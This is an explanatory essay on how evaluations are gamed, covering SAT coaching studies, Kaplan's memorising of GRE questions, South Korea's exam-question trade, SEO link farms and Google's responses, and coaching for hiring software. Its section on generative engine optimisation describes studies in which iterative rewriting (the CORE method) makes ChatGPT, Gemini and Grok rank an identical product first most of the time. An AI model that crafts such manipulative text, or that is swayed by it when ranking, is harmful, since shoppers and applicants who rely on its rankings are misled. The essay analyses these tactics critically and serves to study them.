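ETS's reanalysis, *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT* (Messick, 1980), was more moderate. It found a negligible effect at one of the coaching schools and a gain of 20 to 30 points per section at another. The second school was apparently Stanley Kaplan's, since the profile *Stanley Kaplan* credits his programme with the gain the FTC found and puts it at about 25 points. Messick's main objection was that students had chosen whether to be coached, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the course from differences between the students who took it and those who didn't.

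This problem of self-selection affects nearly all the later research too. The usual remedy is a regression such as

$$\text{SAT}_i = \alpha + \tau C_i + \beta X_i + e_i,$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if student $i$ took a course and 0 otherwise. $X_i$ stands for things the researcher can measure, such as grades, parents' income and an earlier score on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the exam. The effect of coaching is $\tau$, and $e_i$ is everything else. The estimate of $\tau$ is right only if nothing in $e_i$ also influences who takes a course. Motivation probably does. If keener students buy coaching and would have improved more anyway, the regression credits the course with their keenness and $\tau$ comes out too high. If the buyers are mostly students who test badly for their ability, it may come out too low.

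Coaching companies advertised raw gains, with no comparison to uncoached students. Education Week (1998) reported that Kaplan and the Princeton Review each claimed an average rise of more than 100 points on the combined SAT score, for a course costing about $800. But students also improve between sittings without a course, because they are older, have learned more mathematics and have taken the exam before. In *SAT Coaching*, the blogger jefftk recalls that his own score rose by 100 points between the spring of one school year and the autumn of the next. He points out that a tutor with no control group can't tell such a rise from the effect of the tutoring.

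A company can also inflate the gain by lowering the starting score. In 2009 two San Francisco pupils wrote in their school newspaper that Revolution Prep's mock test was much harder than the real SAT, or marked more harshly, so that the real result looked like progress. The company told The Wall Street Journal (2009) that these pupils were outliers.

Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, used a survey of more than 4,000 people who took the SAT in 1995–96, about 500 of whom had attended a coaching programme outside school. They estimated the effect of coaching in several ways, because no single method fully corrects for self-selection. The estimates were all small, at 13 to 18 points in math and less in verbal. ETS, which ran the exam, called the coaching companies' figures "much too high". Both ETS and the College Board, which owned the exam and had sponsored the survey,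 had an interest in a small effect.

Derek Briggs, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had no such interest and got much the same result. His study, *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, used a federal survey that followed a nationally representative sample of pupils from the eighth grade. He put the effect at about 20 points, compared with advertised gains of 150 to 200, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Test prep courses may not affect scores, study says* (2001). He summed up the study to Education Week (2001) by saying, "A gain is different from an effect." A Kaplan vice president criticised the study in the same article. The following year, in his thesis *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference*, Briggs (2002) set out the assumptions behind the regression and the Heckman model, which adds a second equation for who chooses coaching and uses it to correct for differences the researcher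 can't see.

Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching to Estimate the Effect*, instead matched students by propensity score, the probability that a student with given characteristics takes a course, $\Pr(C=1 \mid X)$. They paired coached students with uncoached ones who had about the same probability and compared their results. This method doesn't assume that income or grades have a linear effect on scores, but it still can't match students on unmeasured motivation. Among students who took both the PSAT and the SAT, coaching added 11 to 15 points in math and 6 to 9 in verbal, and only the math effect was statistically significant. Regression led to the same conclusion.

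Domingue and Briggs also found that coaching worked better for students from well-off families and for those who had taken demanding courses. Coaching therefore slightly widens the gap between richer and poorer students, because richer families can buy more of it and their children benefit more from it.

FairTest, a group that campaigns against heavy reliance on standardised tests, has publicised a much larger figure. Its *Redux* describes a summer course in which Jack Kaplan, a mathematics professor, taught 34 students over six summers. Their math scores rose by an average of 78 points. That is the total gain, which may include improvement that would have happened without the course, and 34 students of one teacher don't represent the industry. Still, the result can't simply be dismissed, because the course involved 20 hours of classes and 7 to 12 hours of individual tutoring from a mathematician,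 and some of the rise may have come from students learning mathematics.

By the 2010s Kaplan and the Princeton Review no longer disclosed average gains. Instead, they guaranteed a higher score to individual students who completed all the assignments, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *In college test prep industry, cheaper options available*. Most people improve a little on a second attempt, so such a guarantee costs a company less than it seems to.

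### Whether coached scores still predict anything

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) links admissions records from some of the most selective American colleges to test scores and tax data. Scores strongly predicted success after college, which they would not have done if coaching had ruined the SAT. The credentials that most favoured rich applicants, such as having a parent who attended the college or being a recruited athlete, did not strongly predict success.

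A follow-up study, *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025), compared first-year college grades with applicants' test scores and school grades. Test scores predicted college grades about four times as strongly as school grades did, and they didn't underpredict the performance of students from less advantaged backgrounds. If expensive coaching had pushed rich students' scores well above their ability, poorer students with the same scores should have done better than them at college.

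This evidence comes from students admitted to a few very selective colleges, and rich students may have other advantages at college that make up for an inflated score. An inflation of 20 points would also be hard to detect, but it would do little damage. If combined scores have a standard deviation of 200 and a random half of candidates gain 25 points from coaching, the variance of scores rises by about 0.4%, and a correlation of 0.5 between scores and college grades falls to about 0.499.

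Individual applicants may still lose a place to someone who gained 25 points from paid coaching. The FTC's staff were right that a coachable exam isn't a pure measure of ability, but they went too far in concluding that it was invalid. Validity is a matter of degree, and coaching moved scores by about a tenth of their normal spread.

### The GRE questions that Kaplan memorised

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which ETS also ran, is for applicants to graduate school. In the early 1990s ETS introduced an adaptive computerised version, the GRE-CAT, which chose harder or easier questions according to how the candidate had been doing. Unlike a paper exam that all candidates sit on the same morning, the GRE-CAT ran on many days and drew each candidate's questions from a shared pool, so someone who sat it on Monday could pass questions on to someone who sat it on Friday.

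In the second half of 1994, 22 Kaplan employees took the exam and tried to remember as many questions as they could. They took it in nine cities, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that each employee took the exam only once, yet they told ETS that together they had gathered 70% to 80% of the questions. Chief Judge Motz of the federal court in Baltimore later wrote that the exercise proved questions came up often enough for test-takers to memorise them and pass them on.

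Kaplan presented this as a public service. It took the results to ETS and said it hadn't given any questions to its students. A spokeswoman argued that any student could do the same for a friend (Deseret News, *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found*, 1994). Kaplan also sold preparation for the exam, and it had shown, deliberately or not, that a coaching company could collect questions far more thoroughly than any student.

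ETS suspended the computerised exam for a week in late December and sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Kaplan claimed that someone who took the test twice in six months would know half the questions. ETS denied this, and its spokesman said there was "no chance" students could have cheated this way because the question pools were so large. But ETS also promised more pools, hundreds of extra questions and more scrambling, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995).

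ETS's president, Nancy Cole, later gave a different account under oath. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* cites her deposition, in which she accepted that in November 1994 one or two people with good memories could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. She was concerned that so few people had recovered so many questions, and that their tests had overlapped so much. FairTest also says that Kaplan showed ETS portions of 200 questions. If these were the 70% to 80%, the pool can't have held many more than 290 questions.

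The lawsuit ended in January 1998, when Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again, as Viadero (1998) reported in Education Week. The settlement bound only Kaplan and had no effect on candidates who shared questions among themselves. In *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability*, FairTest wrote that a later lawsuit against the website Scoretop, over questions from the business-school exam, showed that the reuse of questions was still a weakness. FairTest also complained that there was no proof that test-makers had adopted larger, faster-changing question pools, as they said they had.

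Nobody measured how far leaked questions raised GRE scores, since Kaplan kept its collection from its students. Leaked questions could still do much more damage than ordinary coaching, especially when the cut-off is high. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200, a college admits everyone at least 400 points above the average, and one applicant in ten, chosen at random, buys help. If the help adds 25 points, about 3% of those admitted would have missed the cut-off without it, compared with about 37% if the help includes the questions and adds 200 points.

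### How testers limit and detect leaks

A larger pool makes memorising more expensive. Suppose a pool holds 300 questions and every memoriser comes away with 20 of them. If the computer chose questions at random, the chance that all 22 memorisers would miss a particular question is

$$\left(1-\frac{20}{300}\right)^{22} \approx 0.22,$$

so together they would recover about 78% of the pool, close to what Kaplan reported. From a pool of 3,000 they would recover 14%. Getting back to 78% would take about 227 memorisers, roughly ten times as many people for a pool ten times as large. A company with thousands of clients might still consider that worth paying for, and the tester has to write and try out every extra question.

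An adaptive exam doesn't choose at random, however. It picks whichever question will reveal most about the candidate, and some questions are much more informative than others, so the computer keeps choosing them. A question's exposure rate, $p_i$, is the share of candidates who see it. If each candidate answers $n$ questions, and ability doesn't affect which ones they get, the average share of questions that two candidates have in common is

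$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^2.$$

Squaring gives the popular questions extra weight. If a 300-question pool were used evenly and each candidate saw 60 questions, two candidates would have 20% of their questions in common on average. If 80 favourites each went to 60% of candidates and the other 220 questions filled the remaining places evenly, the overlap would be 49%. Candidates can therefore see mostly a small part of a large pool, which may explain why Kaplan kept finding the same questions in pools that ETS called large.

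Testers respond by capping how often each question is shown. In a method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, the computer chooses a question and then decides at random whether to show it, with lower odds for questions that are chosen more often. If it doesn't show the question, it moves on to the next best. With a cap of 25% on every question in the example, the overlap falls from 49% to about 20%, as low as a pool of that size allows. However, candidates get questions less suited to measuring them, so the exam has to be longer or its scores less precise.

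Testers can also retire questions and write new ones, but a new version of an exam is never exactly as hard as the old one. They correct for the difference with a method called equating, in which they include some old questions in the new version and compare how the two groups of candidates did on them. If both groups averaged 12 out of 20 on the shared questions, they are probably about equally able. If the old group averaged 40 on the rest of its exam and the new group averaged 37, the new questions are about three marks harder, and the testers adjust the scores to compensate.

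Leaked questions can distort this calculation. If some of the new candidates have seen the shared questions and the group averages 14 on them, it looks more able than the old group. The new questions then seem harder than they are, and the adjustment raises everyone's score too much, including the scores of candidates who saw no leaked questions. Testers therefore have to protect the shared questions especially carefully, even though they need to use them twice.

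The remaining defence is to look for candidates who knew questions beforehand, which testers call item preknowledge. A candidate's ability should be about the same on old questions as on new ones. Suppose someone gets half of the new questions right, but 19 of 20 old questions of the same difficulty. If their real chance on each question were one half, the probability of getting at least 19 right would be

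$$\frac{20+1}{2^{20}} \approx \frac{1}{50{,}000}.$$

If 400,000 such people took the exam in a year, about eight would get this result by luck, so testers look for other evidence as well, such as correct answers in ten seconds to questions that take other candidates a minute. They may also ask the candidate to sit the exam again. The method requires a comparison with questions that certainly haven't leaked. It works less well if a coach sells questions that resemble the real ones, because a client who has practised on them may do better on old and new questions alike. The same comparison can help reveal contamination, where an AI model's training data includes a benchmark's questions.

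### South Korea's trade in exam questions

South Korea's college entrance exam, the Suneung, has new questions every year, so there is no pool to memorise. Cram schools paid serving teachers to write convincing imitations of its questions. Many of these teachers had helped to set or review the real exam, or had written textbooks for EBS, the public broadcaster whose materials the exam draws on.

In February 2025 the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, identified 249 teachers who had received a total of 21.29 billion won from private education companies, most of it in Seoul and the surrounding province. According to Asia Business Daily's *Daechi and Mokdong Current Teachers Trade Questions with Private Education Companies*, the audit concentrated on teachers paid more than 50 million won between 2018 and 2022. The auditors traced the demand for teachers' questions to the very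 hard items from beyond the school curriculum that kept appearing in the exam. Cram schools competed to supply good imitations.

Some of the sellers ran organised businesses. One teacher recruited eight others with experience of setting or reviewing the exam, and the group sold about 2,000 questions for 660 million won. That is 330,000 won a question, or about $250 at the exchange rate The Korea Times (2024) used for the total. Another teacher assembled a team of 36 teachers who sold through his spouse's company, which took in nearly 1.9 billion won in four years. Asia Business Daily's *Formation of Question Production Teams and Systematic Sales* reports a price range of 100,000 to 500,000 won a question, given by the police. A cram school with thousands of pupils pays very little per pupil at these prices, just as the broker spreads the cost of learning a screen across its clients.

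The audits and court reports show how much money changed hands but not how much anyone's score rose. The trade included very different products. An original question in the style of the exam is practice material, and a good one may teach some mathematics. Prosecutors argued in court that teachers who sold questions and then set them in their own schools' exams had leaked those exams to the cram schools' pupils (박, 2026, *"공교육 신뢰 훼손" vs "정당한 문항 거래"…'스타강사' 현우진, 징역 1년 구형*). Those pupils had an advantage over their classmates that had nothing to do with ability.

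The clearest overlap with the national exam was question 23 of the English section in 2022. It used a passage from *Too Much Information*, a book by a Harvard law professor that had not come out in Korea. Daum's *A dirty cartel of collusion in education* reports that a well-known instructor had used the same passage in a mock exam shortly beforehand. Daum's *BAI investigation exposes deep-rooted CSAT 'private education cartels'* reports that candidates lodged 215 complaints, and that the auditors found staff of the institute that runs the exam had conspired to exclude the complaints from its review. For candidates who had seen the passage, this one question tested memory as well as English.

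The Ministry of Education issued guidelines on teachers' outside work in December 2023 and pressed for discipline in serious cases. In the 2025 audit, auditors asked for disciplinary action or gave notice of misconduct in 29 cases and left the other 220 teachers to the ministry and local education offices. Police also turned to the anti-graft law, which restricts gifts to public officials. Asia Business Daily reported in July 2024 that nobody had previously applied the law to the sale of exam questions. Police eventually referred 100 people to prosecutors, who indicted 46.

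The best-known defendant was Hyun Woo-jin, a star mathematics instructor. Prosecutors accused him of paying two teachers 346 million won, and another teacher 75 million won through a spouse, and asked for a year in prison. In August 2026 the Seoul Central District Court acquitted him and his co-defendants. The law exempts payments that fulfil a private contract, and Financial News' *Woojin Hyun Acquitted at First Trial in CSAT Question Trading Case* (2026) reports that the court judged whether the contract was genuine by the price. Hyun had also paid private companies about as much for questions.

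Prosecutors had argued that Hyun wanted an advantage from teachers who had worked on EBS textbooks and entrance-exam material, according to Korean Law Demystified!'s *Korea's Top Math Tutor Acquitted* (2026). If those teachers had known what was coming in the exam, their questions should have been worth far more than a company's. Hyun paid similar prices for both, which suggests he was buying skilled imitations of exam questions, at least in most cases, though one buyer's accounts can't show that this was true of the whole trade.

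The verdict left other charges open, including those against another instructor, Cho Jung-sik. Prosecutors accused him of paying teachers for questions and of having a teacher obtain EBS textbook files before publication. *'문항 거래' 조정식 혐의 모두 부인…"정당한 거래" 주장* (정, 2026) reports that he denied all the charges at a hearing in April 2026. Advance copies of a textbook that the exam draws on would differ from imitation questions, because other candidates could not have bought the same material from an honest supplier. In October 2026 prosecutors dropped a case against a middle-school teacher who had received 36 million won from three companies. According to Seoul Shinmun's *'대중 판매용' 모의고사 문항 출제한 교사 청탁금지법 무혐의* (2026), they cited insufficient evidence and noted that the questions were for mock exams on sale to the public.

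South Korea has also tried to reduce the demand. The exam's setters now try to leave out "killer questions", the ones cram schools were most eager to imitate. The chair of the setters said that the November 2026 exam distinguished among students by what they had learned in school (Lee, 2026, *Suneung designed to exclude 'killer questions,' as Korean section deemed easier*). The exam still has to rank hundreds of thousands of candidates, so some questions will be hard and cram schools will go on imitating them. But if those questions test what schools teach, more of the practice cram schools sell should cover what pupils are supposed to be learning anyway.

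## Search engine optimisation: two decades of selling what the ranking rewards

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the business of raising a web page's place in the ranking a search engine produces for each query. The engine's owner wants to put the most useful pages first, and ranks them by features such as the words on a page and the links that point to it. A consultant can change those features and often see the result within weeks, and the owner can change the ranking just as quickly. A cram school, by contrast, prepares its pupils for one exam a year. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites a valuation of $80 billion for the SEO industry.

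### PageRank and link farms

Early search engines relied heavily on a page's own words, so a page could rise for "cheap flights" by repeating the phrase. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) classes this as content-based spam, and distinguishes it from link schemes and from pages that hide their real content. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, looked for evidence that a page's owner couldn't simply type in. They treated a link from another site as a recommendation and gave more weight to recommendations from pages that many others recommended. The resulting score, PageRank, is

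$$R(p) = (1-d) + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{R(q)}{L(q)}.$$

The sum runs over every page $q$ that links to page $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor $d$, usually 0.85, reduces what a link passes on, and every page gets the remaining 0.15 whether or not anyone links to it. The definition is circular, since each score depends on others, but a computer can start every page at 1 and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

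Suppose three bloggers admire a shoe shop. Each of them links only to the shop, and the shop links back to all three. If the shop's score is $S$ and each blogger's is $B$, then

$$S = 0.15 + 0.85 \times 3B, \qquad B = 0.15 + 0.85 \times \frac{S}{3},$$

which gives the shop 1.92 and each blogger 0.69. A rival that nobody links to scores 0.15. Its owner now makes some empty pages that link only to the rival, and links back to each of them. With $k$ such pages, the rival's score is $(0.15 + 0.1275k)/0.2775$.

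| Pages linking to the shop | Shop's PageRank |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 3 admiring bloggers | 1.92 |
| 3 empty pages | 1.92 |
| 10 empty pages | 5.14 |
| 100 empty pages | 46.5 |

The bloggers and the empty pages have the same effect because the formula uses only the pattern of links. Each new page adds a base score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of it, so anyone can raise a site's PageRank by making more pages that link to it. The shop's links back to the empty pages return most of its score to them, and they pass it to the shop again. This loop multiplies the effect by about 3.6. SEO practitioners call such a cluster a link farm.

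One defence is to give the starting 0.15 only to pages that people have checked by hand. Researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed a version of this, TrustRank, in 2004. Empty pages then have nothing to pass on unless a trusted page links to them. But this makes a link from a real site more valuable, and real sites can sell links. Under the original formula, a page with a score of 50 and ten outgoing links already passes on 4.25 through each link, as much as 33 empty pages combined. Brokers therefore paid site owners to insert links, much as tradeline brokers paid cardholders.

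The best-documented case of a buyer is the American department store J.C. Penney. In February 2011 The New York Times reported that the store had ranked at or near the top of Google's results for months for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It outranked Samsonite's own site for "Samsonite carry on luggage". An expert the newspaper consulted found more than 2,000 pages with links to J.C. Penney, many on sites about unrelated subjects such as casinos or Bulgarian property. The link text often matched a search term, such as "evening dresses". The company denied authorising the links and fired its search consultants.

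Google confirmed that the links broke its rules and manually lowered J.C. Penney's rankings. On 1 February the store's average position for 59 search terms was 1.3, and by 10 February it was 52. Google had already acted against violations involving the site three times, but hadn't gone back to check whether they continued. J.C. Penney did sell dresses and luggage, so its pages were of some use to searchers. The fall suggests how much its position depended on the links, although a penalty can also push a page below where it would have ranked without them.

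### How consultants learn a secret ranking

PageRank is now one of many signals in Google's ranking, and Google keeps their weights secret. But it publicly advises site owners to write descriptive titles, put important information in text and make pages reachable through ordinary links. Some of this coaching improves the page for readers, and some makes the ranking more accurate without changing the page's substance. A good recipe that exists only as a photograph, for example, is hard for a search engine to find. Adding the text is like teaching a candidate how to read an exam's instructions, because it lets the engine assess what was already there.

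Patents describe methods that Google may or may not use. One, granted in 2010, describes giving more weight to links that readers are more likely to click, so a link in the main text might count for more than one at the foot of the page. Consultants can test ideas about ranking with experiments. For example, an online shop with 2,000 similar product pages might rewrite the titles of a random half and compare how many searchers visit each half. Random assignment separates the effect of the titles from changes in demand or in Google's ranking system.

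Correlation studies are cheaper and easier to misread. The analyst collects the top results for thousands of searches and looks for features that become more common towards the top. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) found an almost perfect correlation in product-review searches between a page's rank and the average number of affiliate links, which earn the page's owner a commission. Higher-ranked pages had more of them. But the researchers averaged over all pages at each rank, which removes most of the variation between pages, and affiliate links couldn't predict where an individual page would rank. The correlation also doesn't mean that Google rewards the links. People who earn commissions have more reason to pay for SEO, which would produce the same pattern.

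More direct evidence came from the US government's antitrust case against Google. At the trial in 2023, a Google vice president described Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of data on which results people click. In a 2016 internal presentation that became an exhibit, Google employees wrote that the company barely understood documents and instead watched how people reacted to them. In May 2024, consultants publicised about 2,500 pages of internal documentation that Google had published by mistake. The pages listed some 14,000 attributes, including counts of good and bad clicks and a score for a whole site's authority. Google's representatives had long played down both kinds of signal in public. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be outdated or incomplete.

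Unlike Fair Isaac's public outline, the documents gave no weights and didn't show which attributes the live ranking used. They mainly gave consultants things to test.

Testing requires accurate measurements of rank. Companies such as Ahrefs and Semrush run rank trackers, programs that send Google many queries and record where each client's pages appear. They pool more results than any site owner could collect. In autumn 2026 they found that some of these results were false. Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026) put the affected share at 5% to 20%, depending on the data provider. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites 8% for one tracker since 13 September, with social media and forum sites replacing the sites it was tracking. Semrush also confirmed the problem (Goodwin, *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools*, 2026).

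A consultant who sees a client's page vanish from such a result may undo a change that was working. False results are therefore a stronger defence than withholding information, because they make the coach's existing knowledge less reliable. However, *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* (Montti, 2026) suggests that Google may instead have wanted to deter AI companies from copying its results. Ahrefs has responded by filtering out abnormal pages and requesting new ones.

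### Panda, Penguin and rented reputations

Two weeks after the J.C. Penney story, Google released an update later known as Panda, which lowered the rankings of sites with large amounts of thin or copied text. Google said it noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Penguin followed in April 2012. It lowered the rankings of sites that had used link schemes and affected about 3.1% of searches in English. Google already gave manual penalties, in which an employee reviews a site and demotes part or all of it. The owner can correct the problem and ask for reconsideration. Manual review can catch a scheme that no algorithm recognises, but the web has far too many pages for Google to rely on it.

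Penguin also made bad links harmful to the site they pointed to. Because owners don't control who links to their sites, a business could now hurt a competitor by buying bad links to its site. Other businesses paid to remove links they had bought a few years earlier. In October 2012 Google introduced a tool that let owners disown links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to ignore most bad links instead of demoting the site. The change protected victims of sabotage, but it also meant that buyers who tried to game the ranking and failed often lost only what they had paid for the links.

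Other sellers charged for the use of a whole site's reputation. A company might pay a newspaper to host a section of coupons or product recommendations, which would rank better than the same pages on an unknown site. SEO practitioners call this parasite SEO, and Fortune (2024) described such "SEO parasites" on legitimate sites that January.

In March 2024 Google introduced a rule against site reputation abuse, and it widened the rule that November. Publishers objected that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews were ordinary sources of income, and that one manual penalty could remove a whole section from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the conduct of very large online platforms. The Commission thought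 the rule affected a "common and legitimate" way for publishers to earn money (JURIST, 2025, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*). Google replied that the investigation could make search results worse (RTÉ).

Google and the publishers disagreed about what the feature meant. Google saw a newspaper's reputation for journalism as little evidence of the quality of coupons that somebody else supplies. Publishers saw a commercial section as part of the newspaper, and one that readers may find useful. A rule based on who supplied a page can't determine whether the page is good.

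Google backed down in Europe in August 2026, facing a possible fine of up to 10% of its global annual turnover. Since 30 August, manual penalties under the rule no longer affect what users see in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, though they still apply elsewhere, so the same page can "rank in Berlin and vanish in Boston" (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*). According to *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy* (Montti, 2026), Google has replaced the penalties there with a system that can rank the affected section separately from the rest of its site. If it works, a newspaper's coupon section would no longer benefit from the newspaper's reputation, but it would not be punished for having used it. The Commission welcomed the change and told Reuters it would monitor how Google applied the new policy (Reuters, 2026, *Google changes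 spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*), but it did not announce an end to the case.

### Product reviews in three search engines

To see whether search engines were winning this contest, Bevendorff and colleagues studied searches for product reviews, where a high rank earns commissions directly. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and ran them on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries over 200 million popular pages on ChatNoir, a research search engine with a simple word-matching formula.

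| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
| Whole comparison collection | 2.35% | not measured |

The right-hand column counts sites, not results. Two of the researchers sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Among Google's, they found only one authentic review site with real product tests, four spam sites, and seven sites that mass-produced superficial reviews. The researchers write in the abstract that the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but their counts show 29% to 42%.

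The study didn't measure what share of results were optimised. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, by Lewandowski and others, that at least 80% of web pages use some SEO. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings* cites a study that judged 58% of more than 250,000 search results to be certainly optimised. Both figures include harmless optimisation, such as a sensible page title, so neither measures how much gaming there is. Affiliate links are also imperfect evidence of gaming, because excellent review sites earn commissions too.

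The comparison with ChatNoir suggests that spammers target the large commercial engines and that those engines are vulnerable to them. But some of ChatNoir's low spam rate may come from being worse at finding reviews, since only 39% of its results looked like reviews, against 54% of Google's.

After Google's updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised pages fell sharply. The number then rose slowly until the next update. Bing cut its number of such links by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a much higher level. Google ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than it started with. Meanwhile, the vocabulary of the results became more repetitive in all the search engines, which the researchers took as a sign of falling quality.

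So the study shows that Google made repeated, mostly temporary gains against affiliate spam. It doesn't show that the amount of spam was growing overall. It covers one commercially attractive kind of search over one year, and nobody asked searchers whether the pages helped them. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found something similar with different queries. Google completed five updates during that study, and only 35.7% of the addresses that a query returned in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024, yet the average quality of the sites had changed little. This suggests that updates can replace most of the results without improving their average quality.

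### Visibility in AI answers

Services such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode answer a question in prose and cite a few web pages. Businesses therefore want the answer to mention them, preferably early and favourably. The trade in securing such mentions is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after a paper that Aggarwal and colleagues first released in 2023.

Researchers studying generative engine optimisation (GEO) gave the language model GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and had it write answers with citations. They then rewrote one of the five sources in various ways and measured its share of the answer's text, giving more weight to text near the beginning. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, adding quotations raised the share from 19.3% to 27.2%, which is the source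 of the claim that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". Repeating keywords, an old SEO tactic, lowered it to 17.7%.

The experiment behind the 40% figure can't show that a real service would find a page, because it began after the search, with the page already among five that the model had to read. Vendors still often present the figure as a promise of a high place in ChatGPT. The experiment also measured a share, so any source that gained did so at the expense of others. When the researchers added citations to sources, the fifth-ranked source gained 115% and the first-ranked source lost 30%. In 2025 Puerto and colleagues tested such rewrites in several domains, with several competitors using them at once. Most of the methods did little or made matters worse, and the gains shrank as more competitors adopted them.

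Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test so far in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They invented 80 brands and published real web pages for six versions of each brand's product. The specifications were identical, and the prices were within 0.2% of a base price. One version had a plain description and plain reviews, and they rewrote each of the other five with a different GEO method. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to read all six pages and rank them.

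With six equal products, each should come first about 17% of the time. After a method called CORE rewrote one product's text, that product came first 76% of the time on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. CORE asks a language model to rank the products, revises the text based on the result and repeats the process. In this study, the final rounds used rankings from ChatGPT, so the text was tuned on one of the engines later used to test it. The product also usually came first on Grok and Gemini, which were not used for tuning.

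Because the products were the same, all of this advantage came from gaming, and the study can't show whether clever wording would lift a bad product above a good one. The researchers also gave the engines the pages' addresses, so this experiment, like the original one, left out the search. The order of the links also affected the results. Reversing the six links raised CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT from 74% to 94%.

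Martinez concludes that no study in the survey showed a lasting effect, across services, on whether AI engines find a page or on what users do afterwards. The services are hard to measure because their answers vary. In one 45-day study of four engines, repeating a question produced source lists that overlapped as much as two lists of ten with five or six sources in common. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a companion study that found very little overlap between the sources that four engines cited for the same question. Unlike tradeline brokers, who could rely on the widely used FICO score, a coach who has learned one engine may therefore have to start again with the next.

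Vendors sell the measurements anyway. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes Ranqo, a platform that sends controlled questions to five AI engines and records whether and how they mention each client. In one study it put 50 questions about customer-management software to each engine ten times, for 2,500 answers. Repetition is sensible because the answers vary so much. Ranqo found that whether an engine mentioned a brand varied much less than the tone of the mention, and that most citations went to other companies' sites rather than the brand's own. But the paper only proposes experiments to test whether following Ranqo's recommendations changes anything, so clients are buying measurements along with advice whose effect nobody has yet established.

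Google says publicly that its AI features need no optimisation beyond ordinary good SEO. OpenAI tells publishers how to let its crawler read their pages and says that nobody can guarantee a top placement. Such advice does little to stop a method like CORE, which uses ordinary text. Kong and colleagues tried an automatic check that compared the numbers in each description with the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions from a method that adds statistics, but only six of the 320 from the other four methods, which include CORE. An engine that demoted false figures would therefore stop the crudest method but hardly hinder the most effective one.

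The language model may offer more protection. When the researchers gave the same descriptions and reviews directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, it usually ranked CORE's version last and ranked the plain one first more often than any other. They don't explain why. However, a coach with access to Claude could use its rankings to guide the next rewrite.

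## Coaches and software for automated hiring screens

A language model that can rank products for a shopper can also rank job applicants. Hiring software also includes several older tools. Résumé parsers extract job titles, dates and qualifications into a database. Matching software compares this data, or just the résumé's wording, with the job description. Video-interview systems record answers to set questions and may score word choice, fluency and tone of voice, and in some cases facial expression, posture and eye movement. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that treating all these steps as one "AI match score" makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell.

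Sellers of résumé services often say that software rejects 75% of résumés before anyone reads them. The figure is usually traced to Preptel, a company that sold résumé optimisation and closed in 2013, and it seems to have no published data behind it. Employers can set automatic rejections, such as for applicants who lack a required licence. But ranking alone can also keep an applicant from being noticed. The freelance marketplace Freelancer.com only ranks applications, and employers stop reading partway down the list. Galdin and Silbert estimate in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) that employers there considered about 12 of the 29 applications for an average coding job before ChatGPT appeared, and about 17 of 63 afterwards.

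### What applicants buy and what they do for free

Résumé scanners help applicants with the matching stage. The applicant uploads a résumé and a job description, and the service lists the words that appear only in the description. Adding a listed skill to the résumé makes the match more accurate if the applicant has that skill; otherwise, it games the screen.

Interview coaching is harder to defend as improvement. In January 2020 Reuters reported on classes in Seoul in which a careers consultant, Park Seong-jung, taught applicants to smile with their eyes instead of forcing a smile with their lips. One interview system Reuters examined counted expressions such as fear and joy. A three-hour package cost up to 100,000 won, or about $86. Nearly a quarter of South Korea's 131 largest companies used AI in hiring or planned to. Reuters gave no figures on whether the lessons raised scores.

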